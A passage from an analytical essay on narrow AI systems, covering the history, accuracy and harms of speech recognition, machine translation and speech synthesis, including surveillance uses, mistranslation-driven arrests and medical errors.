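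The objection is right about blame, since a program that makes fraudulent calls can't be guilty of anything. But it doesn't explain why the harm increases. Companies had neglected their security for years before September 2026, so neglect alone can't explain a sudden rise in attacks. In the fraud example, the criminal is equally dishonest and the victims are equally trusting in both columns of the table. The cheaper program turns a fraud that isn't worth attempting into one with 500 victims.

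The flash crash is even harder to blame on bad people, because nobody needed to intend it. People did write the trading programs and switch them on, but people would also have built and switched on a superhuman machine that escaped their control. If that is enough to blame the danger on people rather than the machine, then no machine could be dangerous, however intelligent it became.

The objection doesn't support the threshold argument. If the danger comes from what people do with machines, it can begin as soon as a machine is useful to them, long before the machine matches human intelligence.

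## Speech recognition: stalled accuracy, then listening at scale

A speech recognizer only turns recorded speech into text, so it is a clear case of a narrow system. Its history bears on both arguments. For much of the 2000s, recognizers made little progress on ordinary phone conversations, even though chips kept getting faster. Intelligence agencies were using recognizers to search phone calls during those same years.

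### How a recognizer turns sound into words

From the late 1980s until about 2010, most recognizers worked in the same way. The program measures how strong the sound is at different pitches over a window of about 25 milliseconds, then moves forward 10 milliseconds and measures again. A second of speech becomes about 100 lists of numbers. The program then looks for the sequence of words, W, that best explains the measurements, X:

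best W = the W with the largest P(X | W) × P(W)

P(X | W) is the probability of those sounds if somebody says those words, and P(W) is the probability that anybody would say those words.

The first probability comes from a hidden Markov model, which treats each word as a chain of short pieces of sound called states. At every step the speaker either stays in the same state or moves to the next, so the model can match both slow and fast speech. The model describes the range of likely sounds for each state with a mixture of bell curves. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sound and has to infer which states produced it.

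The second probability comes from counting how often words follow one another in a large collection of text. Robert Fortner's *Rest in Peas* (2010) gives the example of "serve as the inspiration," which is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation." If a recording fits "installation" twice as well, "inspiration" is still five times as likely overall, so the program chooses it. That choice is usually right, but the program will make the same one when a sculptor is describing an installation.

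The program can't score every possible sentence, so it drops unlikely candidates as it goes, much as a chess program drops bad moves. With a faster chip, it can keep more candidates. But once it reliably finds the sentence with the highest score, keeping more candidates doesn't improve accuracy. The remaining mistakes come from the probabilities used to score the sentences, and improving those probabilities takes a better model or more data.

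### Counting the errors

Researchers compare a program's transcript with a careful human one and calculate the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a doctor says "do not take the blue pill before you drive," which is nine words, and the program writes "do take the blue bill before you drive home." It dropped "not," replaced "pill" with "bill" and inserted "home." It made three errors in nine words, a rate of 33%.

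The measure counts all three errors equally, although only the missing "not" could hurt somebody. A transcript with a low error rate can therefore be more dangerous than one with a high rate. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a program can insert any number of words that nobody said.

### The years when accuracy stood still

Speech recognition did poorly at first on Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between strangers. ISIP, a speech research group, lists early experiments with error rates between 45% and 55%. Accuracy improved quickly in the late 1990s. In May 2010, Fortner argued that it had stopped improving in 2001, with about 80% of words correct, while people get as many as 98% right. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and found no change.

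If chips doubled in power every two years, they became about 20 times as powerful between 2001 and 2010. Data grew too, and in 2006 Google published word counts from a trillion words of text. Fortner concluded that "adding data or computing power made no difference," and that computers would need something like human understanding to recognize speech as people do.

Roberto Pieraccini, a speech researcher who was then chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He objected that an accuracy figure means nothing without context. Recognizers tuned to a particular job got more than 90% of words right, and callers were using them to check flights and manage bank accounts. He also denied that research had died. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had cut its funding for systems that hold conversations, but after the September 11,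 2001, attacks it paid for a large program called GALE to interpret huge volumes of speech and text, mostly for security.

Fortner also wrongly gave 2002 as the last year in which the US standards agency NIST tested recognizers on conversational speech. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on phone conversations in 2003 and 2004. In a comment on Econlib (2010), Mark Bahner pointed out that Fortner had reproduced a curve that ended in 2002 and left out another that showed improvement until 2004.

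Dictation also got better. In 2004, Mike Bliss read a poem to his computer, which transcribed "it tries to understand" as "it tries to oven." According to Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, he tried again in 2008, and after five minutes of training on his voice, the software got all but two words right. One poem is weak evidence, and transcribing one careful reader with software trained on his voice is much easier than transcribing a conversation between strangers.

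These objections show that speech recognition was useful and still improving in places, but not that faster chips were solving the problem Fortner wrote about. In 2011, a good conventional recognizer still got more than a quarter of the words wrong on one standard set of phone calls.

Bahner also could not believe that a computer with a faster processor and far more memory would fail to do dramatically better, "even if that software had not changed a bit." He was right that speed mattered for dictation programs, which must keep up with the speaker. The makers of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a popular dictation program, chose simplified methods that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, so a faster desktop let them use better ones. But someone still had to add the better method to the program, and nobody yet had one good enough for open conversation.

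### What ended the slow period

Pieraccini had predicted that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better method. In June 2010, a month after Fortner's essay, George Dahl, a University of Toronto student, started an internship at Microsoft.

Dahl worked with Microsoft's researchers on deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of adjustable numbers. Researchers had tried simpler networks on speech since the 1980s, but hidden Markov models with bell curves had beaten them on large vocabularies. The new system replaced only the bell curves, using a network that took in the sound measurements and gave a probability for each of several thousand tiny fragments of speech. Chang (2011) reports in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* that the change cut errors in spoken web searches by 16%.

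Seide, Li and Yu (2011) ran a larger test on phone calls. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, they reduced the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, with a little over 300 hours of training speech. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues noted in a 2012 review, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, that a conventional system needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much data, to reach 18.6% on the same test.

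The method needed fast chips. Training took about 20 days on graphics processors, which could do almost 500 calculations at once. If an ordinary processor had been ten times slower, each run would have taken more than six months, and few researchers would have tried many variations.

Huang, Baker and Reddy, three pioneers of speech recognition, give most of the credit for the field's progress to statistical learning, supported by computing power and huge amounts of training data (*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, 2014). They had about a million times as much computing power for training as in 1976, and they thought the basic algorithms had not changed substantially in 40 years. This strongly supports the case for hardware, since an idea from the 1970s became a useful product largely because computers became powerful enough. Hannun, in *The History of Speech Recognition to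 the Year 2030* (2021), credits the progress of the 2010s to transcribed data, graphics chips and better methods, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

The stall shows why none of these accounts supports the speed argument's second premise, that machines become more intelligent whenever chips get faster. Chips became about twenty times as powerful, but accuracy improved little while researchers kept the old acoustic model. Error rates then fell by a third in one step when researchers switched to a different model that used the extra power. Faster chips made this advance possible, but they didn't determine when it happened.

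### How good recognizers are now

Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their system had matched professional transcribers. The professionals got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. IBM researchers suspected that careful people could do better and hired their own transcribers, the best of whom got only 6.8% wrong on CallHome. IBM's paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), called human parity "a distant dream" for such calls.

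Later systems achieved error rates below 5% on Switchboard, though most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data. Hannun notes that machines had outperformed people on two common benchmarks years earlier, but people still understood speech better in most settings.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognizers on recordings that include audiobooks, meetings and financial calls. In March 2026, a model from Cohere had the lowest average error rate on short English clips, at 5.42%. On longer recordings, it got 9.73% of words wrong, while the best system got 7.32% wrong. Longer recordings tend to contain more hesitations, repetitions and half-finished sentences. Few of the tests resemble a phone call from a noisy street, so error rates on such calls are probably higher.

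Foreign accents hinder speech recognition much less than they used to. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested five systems on English spoken by native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. The best systems had error rates of about 5% when the speakers read sentences aloud and about 6% when they told a story in their own words.

The gap between languages is wider. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a recognizer built at Meta for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had covered. Measured by wrong characters rather than wrong words, its average error rate was about 3% for languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed recordings and 18% for those with less than 10 hours. Using a much larger sound-processing network reduced errors from 7.8% to 5.6% on a test of 81 languages.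 But faster chips can't supply the missing recordings, and Meta had to pay native speakers to make them.

### From recorded calls to searchable text

Governments could record phone calls long before they could use most of the recordings. Listening to a recording takes about as long as the call did, so a full-time listener gets through perhaps 2,000 hours a year. Speech recognition software turns each call into text with a time, a phone number and a location attached. An analyst can then search millions of calls for a name or an address as easily as email, and listen only to the matches.

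On the leaderboard, one Nvidia model transcribed English at 3,390 times the speed of speech, with an error rate of 6.05%, on a single A100, a chip from 2020. At that speed, the chip transcribes more speech in an hour than a full-time listener would hear in a year and a half.

Agencies began doing this while accuracy was stalled. In 2015, The Intercept published documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden showing that the US National Security Agency had been converting calls into rough, searchable text for about a decade. An analyst looking for a name doesn't need a perfect transcript. If a recognizer gets each word right 80% of the time and a caller says the name three times, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

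That calculation assumes the errors are independent, and they often aren't. Huang, Baker and Reddy warn that recognizers tend to replace unusual words with common ones that sound similar, so a program might miss the same rare name every time. An agency can reduce the problem by giving the program a list of likely names. In one experiment that Hannun cites, giving a recognizer the user's contact list raised the share of names it caught from 2.4% to 73.5%.

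US prisons have also moved from recording calls to searching them. In 2021, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported on Verus, a system that transcribes prisoners' calls and scans them for keywords. Its stated purpose was to prevent crime and suicide, but officials in Calhoun County, Alabama, used it to find prisoners praising the jail's cleanliness, which could help the county fight lawsuits. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that Securus, a large prison phone company, had trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was testing its use in detecting planned crimes. These systems also monitor the people prisoners call, most of whom have not been convicted of any crime.

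### Unit 8200 and the store of Palestinian calls

In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service since 2022. The unit turned to Microsoft because the army's own servers couldn't hold so much material, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Sources said the project's goal was a million calls an hour.

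Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, although it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”* (2025) equates this to about 200 million hours of audio. One person would need 100,000 working years to listen to it all. At the leaderboard's top speed for that Nvidia model, 100 chips could transcribe it in 25 days. Transcribing Arabic phone calls would probably be slower and less accurate, but even at a tenth of the speed it would take less than nine months.

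The Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, which it could then compare with its own AI targeting systems, according to an Associated Press investigation that Fortune describes. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* cites reports that they also used such information in the West Bank to blackmail people, detain them, or justify killings afterward.

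Much of this account depends on unnamed sources, but Microsoft confirmed part of it. In May 2025, the company said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, Microsoft (2025) announced a new review by an outside law firm and said its terms prohibited storing calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

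IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* suggests that the staff in Israel who knew most about the project told the reviewers the least, which may be why the first review failed. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* (2026) reports that Microsoft's head in Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation.

The outside review ended in June 2026, and Microsoft promised stricter checks on contracts with security agencies. But neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the stored data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft said customer privacy prevented it from doing so. In a proposal published by IPJC (2026), shareholders complain that journalists, rather than the company's own human rights checks, discovered the misuse.

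Losing one supplier may not have stopped the surveillance. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

### A million false alarms

Suppose an agency screens 100 million calls and has good reason to investigate 10,000 of them. Its program flags 99% of those calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

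| | Relevant calls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,900 | 999,900 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,990,100 |

The program flags just over a million calls, and only about 1% of them are relevant. As with the program that matched phone locations, most flags are wrong because irrelevant cases are far more common than relevant ones. If the program wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the irrelevant calls, it would still raise about 100,000 false alarms, and 9% of its flags would be correct.

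The same program is very useful to the agency. If calls last three minutes on average, listening to all of them would take 2,500 people a year. Listening only to the flagged ones would take about 25 people, and they would find 99% of what the agency wanted.

### Whether poor accuracy protects people

Someone who fears surveillance might hope that speech recognizers stay inaccurate. A program that transcribes a dialect poorly will miss many conversations in it, and speakers of a language with few recordings are harder to monitor by machine.

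A poor speech recognizer protects only the people whose calls it misses. Callers it flags by mistake are worse off, particularly if officials act on the transcript without playing the recording. Better accuracy would reduce false alarms in a fixed number of calls, but an agency might respond by screening more. If it cut its false-alarm rate to a tenth and screened ten times as many calls, it would flag as many innocent conversations as before. The best protection is therefore to limit which calls an agency may collect and to require that somebody check the recording before anyone acts on the transcript.

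Speech recognition systems also make more errors with some groups of speakers than with others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems were trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

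Recognizers have improved a great deal since then, and the leaderboard's test of long recordings now includes CORAAL, the collection of interviews with Black Americans that Koenecke's team used. But the test averages the CORAAL results with those from business calls and talks, so we can't tell from the average whether the gap has closed.

### Words that nobody said

Older recognizers often produced nonsense that a reader would notice, such as "it tries to oven." Many newer ones use a single neural network that converts sound directly into text. One part of the network processes the audio. Another part, which works much like a language model, writes the transcript a piece at a time, using both the sound and the words it has already written. During a pause or a stretch of noise, the sound provides little information, and this part can continue with a fluent sentence that nobody said.

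In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues examined this problem in Whisper, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI. In 2023 they ran about 13,000 short recordings through it, many of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in just over 1% of the recordings. People with aphasia had a higher rate than the others (1.7% against 1.2%), probably because they pause for longer. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or a false claim about somebody. In one recording, Whisper turned a remark about a boy taking an umbrella into a story about a killing.

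Rates from other users vary widely. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that a University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he began trying to improve the model. These figures can't be compared directly, because invented text has more chances to appear in a long recording than in a clip of a few seconds, and people who had noticed problems may have been more likely to talk to reporters.

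When Koenecke's team reran the affected recordings in December 2023, most of the invented text was gone, probably because OpenAI had changed how Whisper handled silence. The team found no comparable inventions in speech recognizers from several other companies. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) found that three small components of one version of Whisper were responsible for most of the text it invented for recordings without speech. Retraining those components removed more than 80% of that text, with almost no loss of accuracy on real speech.

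A better recognizer doesn't correct the transcripts an older one has already produced. Nabla's Whisper-based tool had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits, and the Associated Press found that the company deleted the original recordings for data safety. If the tool added a symptom or drug that nobody had mentioned and the doctor didn't notice at the time, no recording was left to check.

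## Machine translation: useful output and trusted errors

People who rely on a translation usually can't read the original, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake. A doctor who reads a faulty transcript was at least present for the conversation and may notice an invented symptom. Translation was also the subject of one of the earliest failed forecasts about computers, and faster machines did not make that forecast come true.

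### Hand-written rules and the forecast of 1954

On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It ran on an IBM 701 and used a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind it, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" within five years, perhaps three.

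A rule-based translator looks up each word in a dictionary, then applies rules for word endings, word order and the choice between meanings. Linguists have to write every entry and rule by hand. The computer needs enough memory to hold the dictionary and enough speed to search it.

The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded machine translation research for about a decade (Hutchins, 1996) when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reviewed the results. ALPAC (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect." Its report included four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian word *mir* means both "world" and "peace," and one program gave both meanings, producing "countries of the world/peace." Another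 translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets." In a test on physics papers, people who read unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

By 1964 the fastest computers were more than a hundred times as fast as the IBM 701, yet ALPAC pointed out that the sentences from 1954 were more readable than the new output. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Georgetown team had chosen easy sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." That choice had also misled people, because success on selected sentences was very weak evidence that a machine could translate ordinary text.

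Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, wrote to the committee that if fully automatic translation was possible at all, rapid advances in computers would make it economical. But whether it was possible depended on basic knowledge that researchers didn't have, and he thought nobody could predict when they would get it. Most funders stopped supporting the work before the question was settled. Nelson (1967) counted only a small number of American institutions still working on the problem.

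### Learning from translated text

The missing knowledge came largely from examples. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began training a program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. To translate a French sentence F, it looked for the English sentence E that satisfied

best E = the E with the largest P(F | E) × P(E)

The formula has the same form as the one used in older speech recognizers. P(F | E) measures how well the two sentences match in meaning, and P(E) measures how likely someone is to write that English sentence.

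The program learned which words match by counting how often they appeared in paired sentences. Suppose the collection pairs "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower." At first the program treats every possible word match within a pair as equally likely. But "la" occurs with "the" twice, and with "house" and "flower" only once each, so the program raises the probability that "la" means "the." That makes "maison" the more likely match for "house." Repeated over millions of sentences, this process builds a dictionary automatically. Later versions matched whole phrases.

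This method needed far more computing than the rules did because the program had to pass through the collection many times and store huge tables. It also needed parallel text, the same material in two languages. Parliaments and international organizations produce plenty of it in French or Spanish, but little exists in Maasai.

Neural translators replace the tables with a network that converts the source sentence into numbers, then writes the translation piece by piece. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained one on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences, which took about ten days on eight graphics processors. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer and tested it first on translation. The smaller of its two versions scored higher from English to German than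 Google's earlier LSTM system, with about a seventh of the training compute.

General language models, trained on enormous amounts of text in many languages, now produce most of the best translations, but specialized training still matters a lot. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a translation model that outscored some general models that used more than 30 times as much compute per answer. Extra compute also helped. When one general model, Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned before translating, its average score rose from 68 to 79 out of 100. AI judges gave these scores, and human judges don't always agree with them.

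### How close machines are to professional translators

The best-known human evaluation is an annual contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. For the 2025 round, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues selected news articles, social media posts and speech for their difficulty, and added some fiction (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each translated passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

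| From English into | Best system | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because different people judged each language. Professional translations were in the top group for six of the 15 language pairs that included them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and it matched or beat the professionals in ten.

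On this test, the best system was at least as good as a professional in most of the languages, but not in Icelandic, Estonian or Japanese. The Maasai scores probably reflect the test more than the machines, since even the human translation scored below 10. Systems also often answered in Swahili instead of Maasai.

The professionals in the contest did ordinary commercial work, without the extra checking that a sworn or published translation gets. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages from earlier WMT rounds, depending on the languages. Annotators also disagree with each other. When several of them scored the same Chinese translations in 2025, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) scored part of the 2024 test in several ways, and a human translation ranked first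 under one method and Claude 3.5 under another.

People did better in the 2026 results. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated that year's human scores for 16 language pairs and found that translations people had written from scratch had the highest average. Human translations existed for only six of the pairs, so this isn't a clear win. People who edited machine output came second or eighth, depending on whether the average gave equal weight to documents or to passages.

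Outside contests, mistakes remain common. Tencent checked 5,000 everyday translations by its previous model and found an accuracy problem in 56% of them. Its new model produces 43% fewer translations with such mistakes, which would still leave mistakes in about a third of translations.

### Errors along a chain

In October 2012, Rick Rashid, then Microsoft's head of research, gave a talk in Tianjin, China, that his audience could hear in Mandarin moments after he spoke. One program turned his English into text. A second translated the words into Chinese and put them in Chinese order. A third read the result aloud in a voice like Rashid's, which Microsoft had built from recordings of about an hour of his English and a few hours of a Chinese speaker's speech. Rashid said that neural networks had reduced the first program's errors from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight.

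Errors build up along such a chain. If each of three stages handles 95% of sentences correctly, the errors are independent and no stage repairs another's mistake, the share of sentences that come out right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or about 86%. For the whole chain to reach 95%, each stage would have to reach 98.3%. The Tianjin recognizer was well short of that. With one word in eight wrong, only about 26% of ten-word sentences would have reached the translator intact.

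A later stage can sometimes repair an error. If the recognizer outputs "take the blue bill," the translation program may correct "bill" to "pill" using the rest of the sentence. But if the recognizer drops the "not" from "do not take," nothing in the text shows that a word is missing. The later stages also hide the mistake, because the listener hears a grammatical sentence in a natural voice, with no sign that the recognizer's output was uncertain.

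According to Kocmi and colleagues, speech was the hardest kind of material in the 2025 WMT scores, probably because of mistakes in the automatic transcripts. The best score from English into Estonian was 97 for fiction and 71 for speech. In the 2026 scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 79 on spoken material, according to figures in Kanojia and colleagues. Human translations scored 83, though on fewer languages.

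Live translation is now an ordinary product. In 2025, Google added it to video calls, starting with English and Spanish, in a voice that imitates the speaker's. Apple added it to its AirPods earphones the same year. Google researchers also described a single network that turns speech directly into translated speech about two seconds behind the speaker, compared with four or five seconds for a chain of separate programs. The single network avoids handoffs between programs, but it can still mistranslate.

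Faster chips can shorten only part of the delay in live translation. A German speaker may say, in effect, "I have the contract yesterday not signed." In English, "not signed" belongs near the beginning of the sentence, so a machine translating into English must wait for the speaker to finish or guess.

### An arrest over "good morning"

On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit. In the caption, he wished people a good morning in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

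No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017). Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo seemed to confirm the translation. The police discovered the mistake while questioning the man and released him. They confirmed that they had mistakenly arrested him on suspicion of incitement, but the account of the software's role comes from the newspaper Haaretz, according to *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017).

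The cause of the mistranslation is uncertain. Some readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested that the software had confused the greeting with a similar-looking word for slaughter. Others thought that its training data contained too little everyday Arabic, or that it had picked a rare dictionary meaning, "to attack in the morning." Facebook had announced a switch to neural translation that August, but nobody has shown that this caused the error.

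Facebook's translator was a narrow system with no understanding of what an attack is. It caused harm because police used it in a procedure where officers treated its output as a man's own words.

### Asylum claims and medical instructions

Asylum decisions are especially vulnerable to small translation errors because officials look for inconsistencies between an applicant's statements. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported the case of a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan who had told US officials in an interview that she went through a particular event alone. Her written statement seemed to say that other people were with her, and a court rejected her claim. A human translator later found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we."

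In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency department instructions, 647 sentences in all. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

Those rates are per sentence, but patients take home a whole set, which averages six or seven sentences. If errors are independent, about 42% of the Chinese sets would contain at least one potentially harmful sentence. The share would be lower if these errors cluster in a few difficult documents.

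Two years later, Breena Taira and colleagues tested common emergency instructions in more languages. Google Translate kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, but only 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. One Armenian version told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. In Chinese, a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, became a warning to stop eating soybeans.

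Newer systems are much better, though more so in some languages than in others. When another team compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on children's discharge instructions in 2024, the machines did about as well in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, they made more errors that could matter to a child's health.

### Why fluent mistakes are hard to notice

The soybean error is the more dangerous of the two. A patient would recognize "anti-tank missile" as a mistake, but could easily give up soybeans and go on taking too much of a blood thinner.

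A reader who knows only the target language can judge whether a sentence sounds natural, which is P(E) in the formula above, but not whether it matches the original, which is P(F | E). "Countries of the world/peace" was ugly, but the slash showed exactly where the program had not chosen between two meanings. A neural translator normally picks one meaning and writes a smooth sentence around it. As translators improve, readers therefore lose the awkward phrases that used to warn them. In a small 2018 study by Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat, clumsy translations damaged people's trust much more than fluent translations with the wrong meaning did.

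Fluent but bad translations can also get high scores from automatic checkers, even those that compare the translation with the source. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models produce up to 26 translations of each document and used scoring programs to choose the best. In about 145 of 3,277 cases, the chosen text was in the wrong language. For Kazakh, the programs chose fluent Russian for 51 of 198 documents. Adding a language detector fixed this, but not the wider problem of overrating fluent text. When the final method chose a translation from one of the smaller open models, human judges scored it 14 to 17 points below the leading systems' translations.

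Other teams also use extra compute this way. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated many candidate translations of each passage and had language models vote between pairs of them. In their tests, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. But translation has no tool as reliable as a proof checker for picking the right answer.

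### Fraud and propaganda in other languages

Machine translation lets criminals target people whose language they can't write. In 2023, the security company Abnormal Security described two groups that impersonated company executives and asked employees to transfer money. Together, the groups wrote in at least 13 languages, apparently using Google Translate. A survey by another security company, Proofpoint, found that the share of organizations reporting this kind of fraud rose 35% in a year in Japan and 31% in South Korea. Proofpoint suggested that language barriers had protected these countries and that AI was removing them.

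That is plausible, but the survey doesn't separate translation from other causes, and both companies sell protection against such fraud. Machine translation saves little for a gang that sends the same email to a million people, because the gang needs only one translation and could always have paid somebody a few dollars for it. It saves much more when every victim needs a separate conversation, as in a romance fraud that runs for weeks.

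For propaganda, the best evidence suggests that machine translation adds more output than influence. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models and were linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. Several used the models to translate or write posts in languages including French and Korean. OpenAI found no meaningful increase in their audiences. It has reasons to play down the misuse of its own product, and it can report only the campaigns it catches. Still, the result makes sense, because translation doesn't give a propagandist readers or a reason for them to believe the message.

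### When the alternative is no translation

Defenders of machine translation reply that it should be compared with what people would otherwise have, which is often no translation at all. A hospital may have no Armenian interpreter at three in the morning, and accurate English instructions don't help a patient who can't read them.

Going without an interpreter is also risky. In 2012, Glenn Flores and colleagues studied 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments. The share of communication errors that could have affected the child's health was 12% with a professional interpreter, 22% with a relative or another untrained person, and 20% with no interpreter. These are percentages of errors, not sentences, so they can't be compared with the Google Translate figures. They do show that an untrained interpreter is a poor standard for judging safety.

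The clearest large-scale benefit of machine translation is in trade. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu studied eBay's introduction of a new translation system in 2014 and found that it increased exports on the site by 10.9%. The system was only a moderate improvement on what eBay had used before, so the benefit over no translation may be larger. But translation errors on eBay usually do little harm, because a buyer who receives the wrong phone case can send it back.

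The reply is strong in the case of the patient at three in the morning. Khoong's team accepted machine translation as a supplement to other instructions, with a warning that it might be wrong. But the reply doesn't excuse the arrest at Beitar Illit. Arabic is widely spoken in the region, and the police could have asked almost any Arabic speaker to read the caption before they went to find the man who wrote it.

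## Speech synthesis: imitating a person without understanding one

A speech synthesizer, a program that reads text aloud, can do harm even when it works perfectly, unlike the translation at Beitar Illit, which did harm because it was wrong. Listeners may believe that a particular person is speaking, though the program can imitate the voice without understanding the words or knowing anything about the person. The Asilomar researchers discussed such a tool for criminals as a thought experiment in 2009, and now anyone can rent one for a few dollars a month.

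### Joining recorded fragments

Until 2016, the most natural-sounding synthesizers usually used recordings of one person. A company recorded a professional speaker for many hours and cut the recordings into short fragments. To say a new sentence, the program searched for a series of fragments that matched the required sounds and joined smoothly.

A faster chip let the program compare more combinations, but couldn't supply a sound the speaker had never recorded. If she had read everything calmly, the program couldn't sound frightened. To offer another voice, the company had to hire another speaker and start again.

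### WaveNet and the cost of one sample at a time

Digital audio is a long list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. One second of speech takes at least 16,000 of them. WaveNet, a neural network that van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, built at Google DeepMind, generates these numbers itself instead of copying them from recordings. It predicts each sample from the earlier ones, so the probability of a recording with T samples is

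P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A language model writes text in the same way, one token after another. To make WaveNet read a sentence, the researchers also gave it the speech sounds in the text, with their timing and pitch.

Without text as input, WaveNet produced invented words in a realistic tone of voice, complete with the sounds of breathing and mouth movements. It generated audio based on only about the previous 300 milliseconds, or two or three speech sounds, so it had learned the sound of speech but not its content.

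Listeners rated the naturalness of US English speech from 1 to 5. Speech made by joining recorded fragments scored 3.86, WaveNet's speech 4.21 and real recordings 4.55. WaveNet therefore closed about half the gap between joined fragments and real speech. Both programs used the same 24.6 hours of recordings from one speaker, so the improvement came from the method, not extra data.

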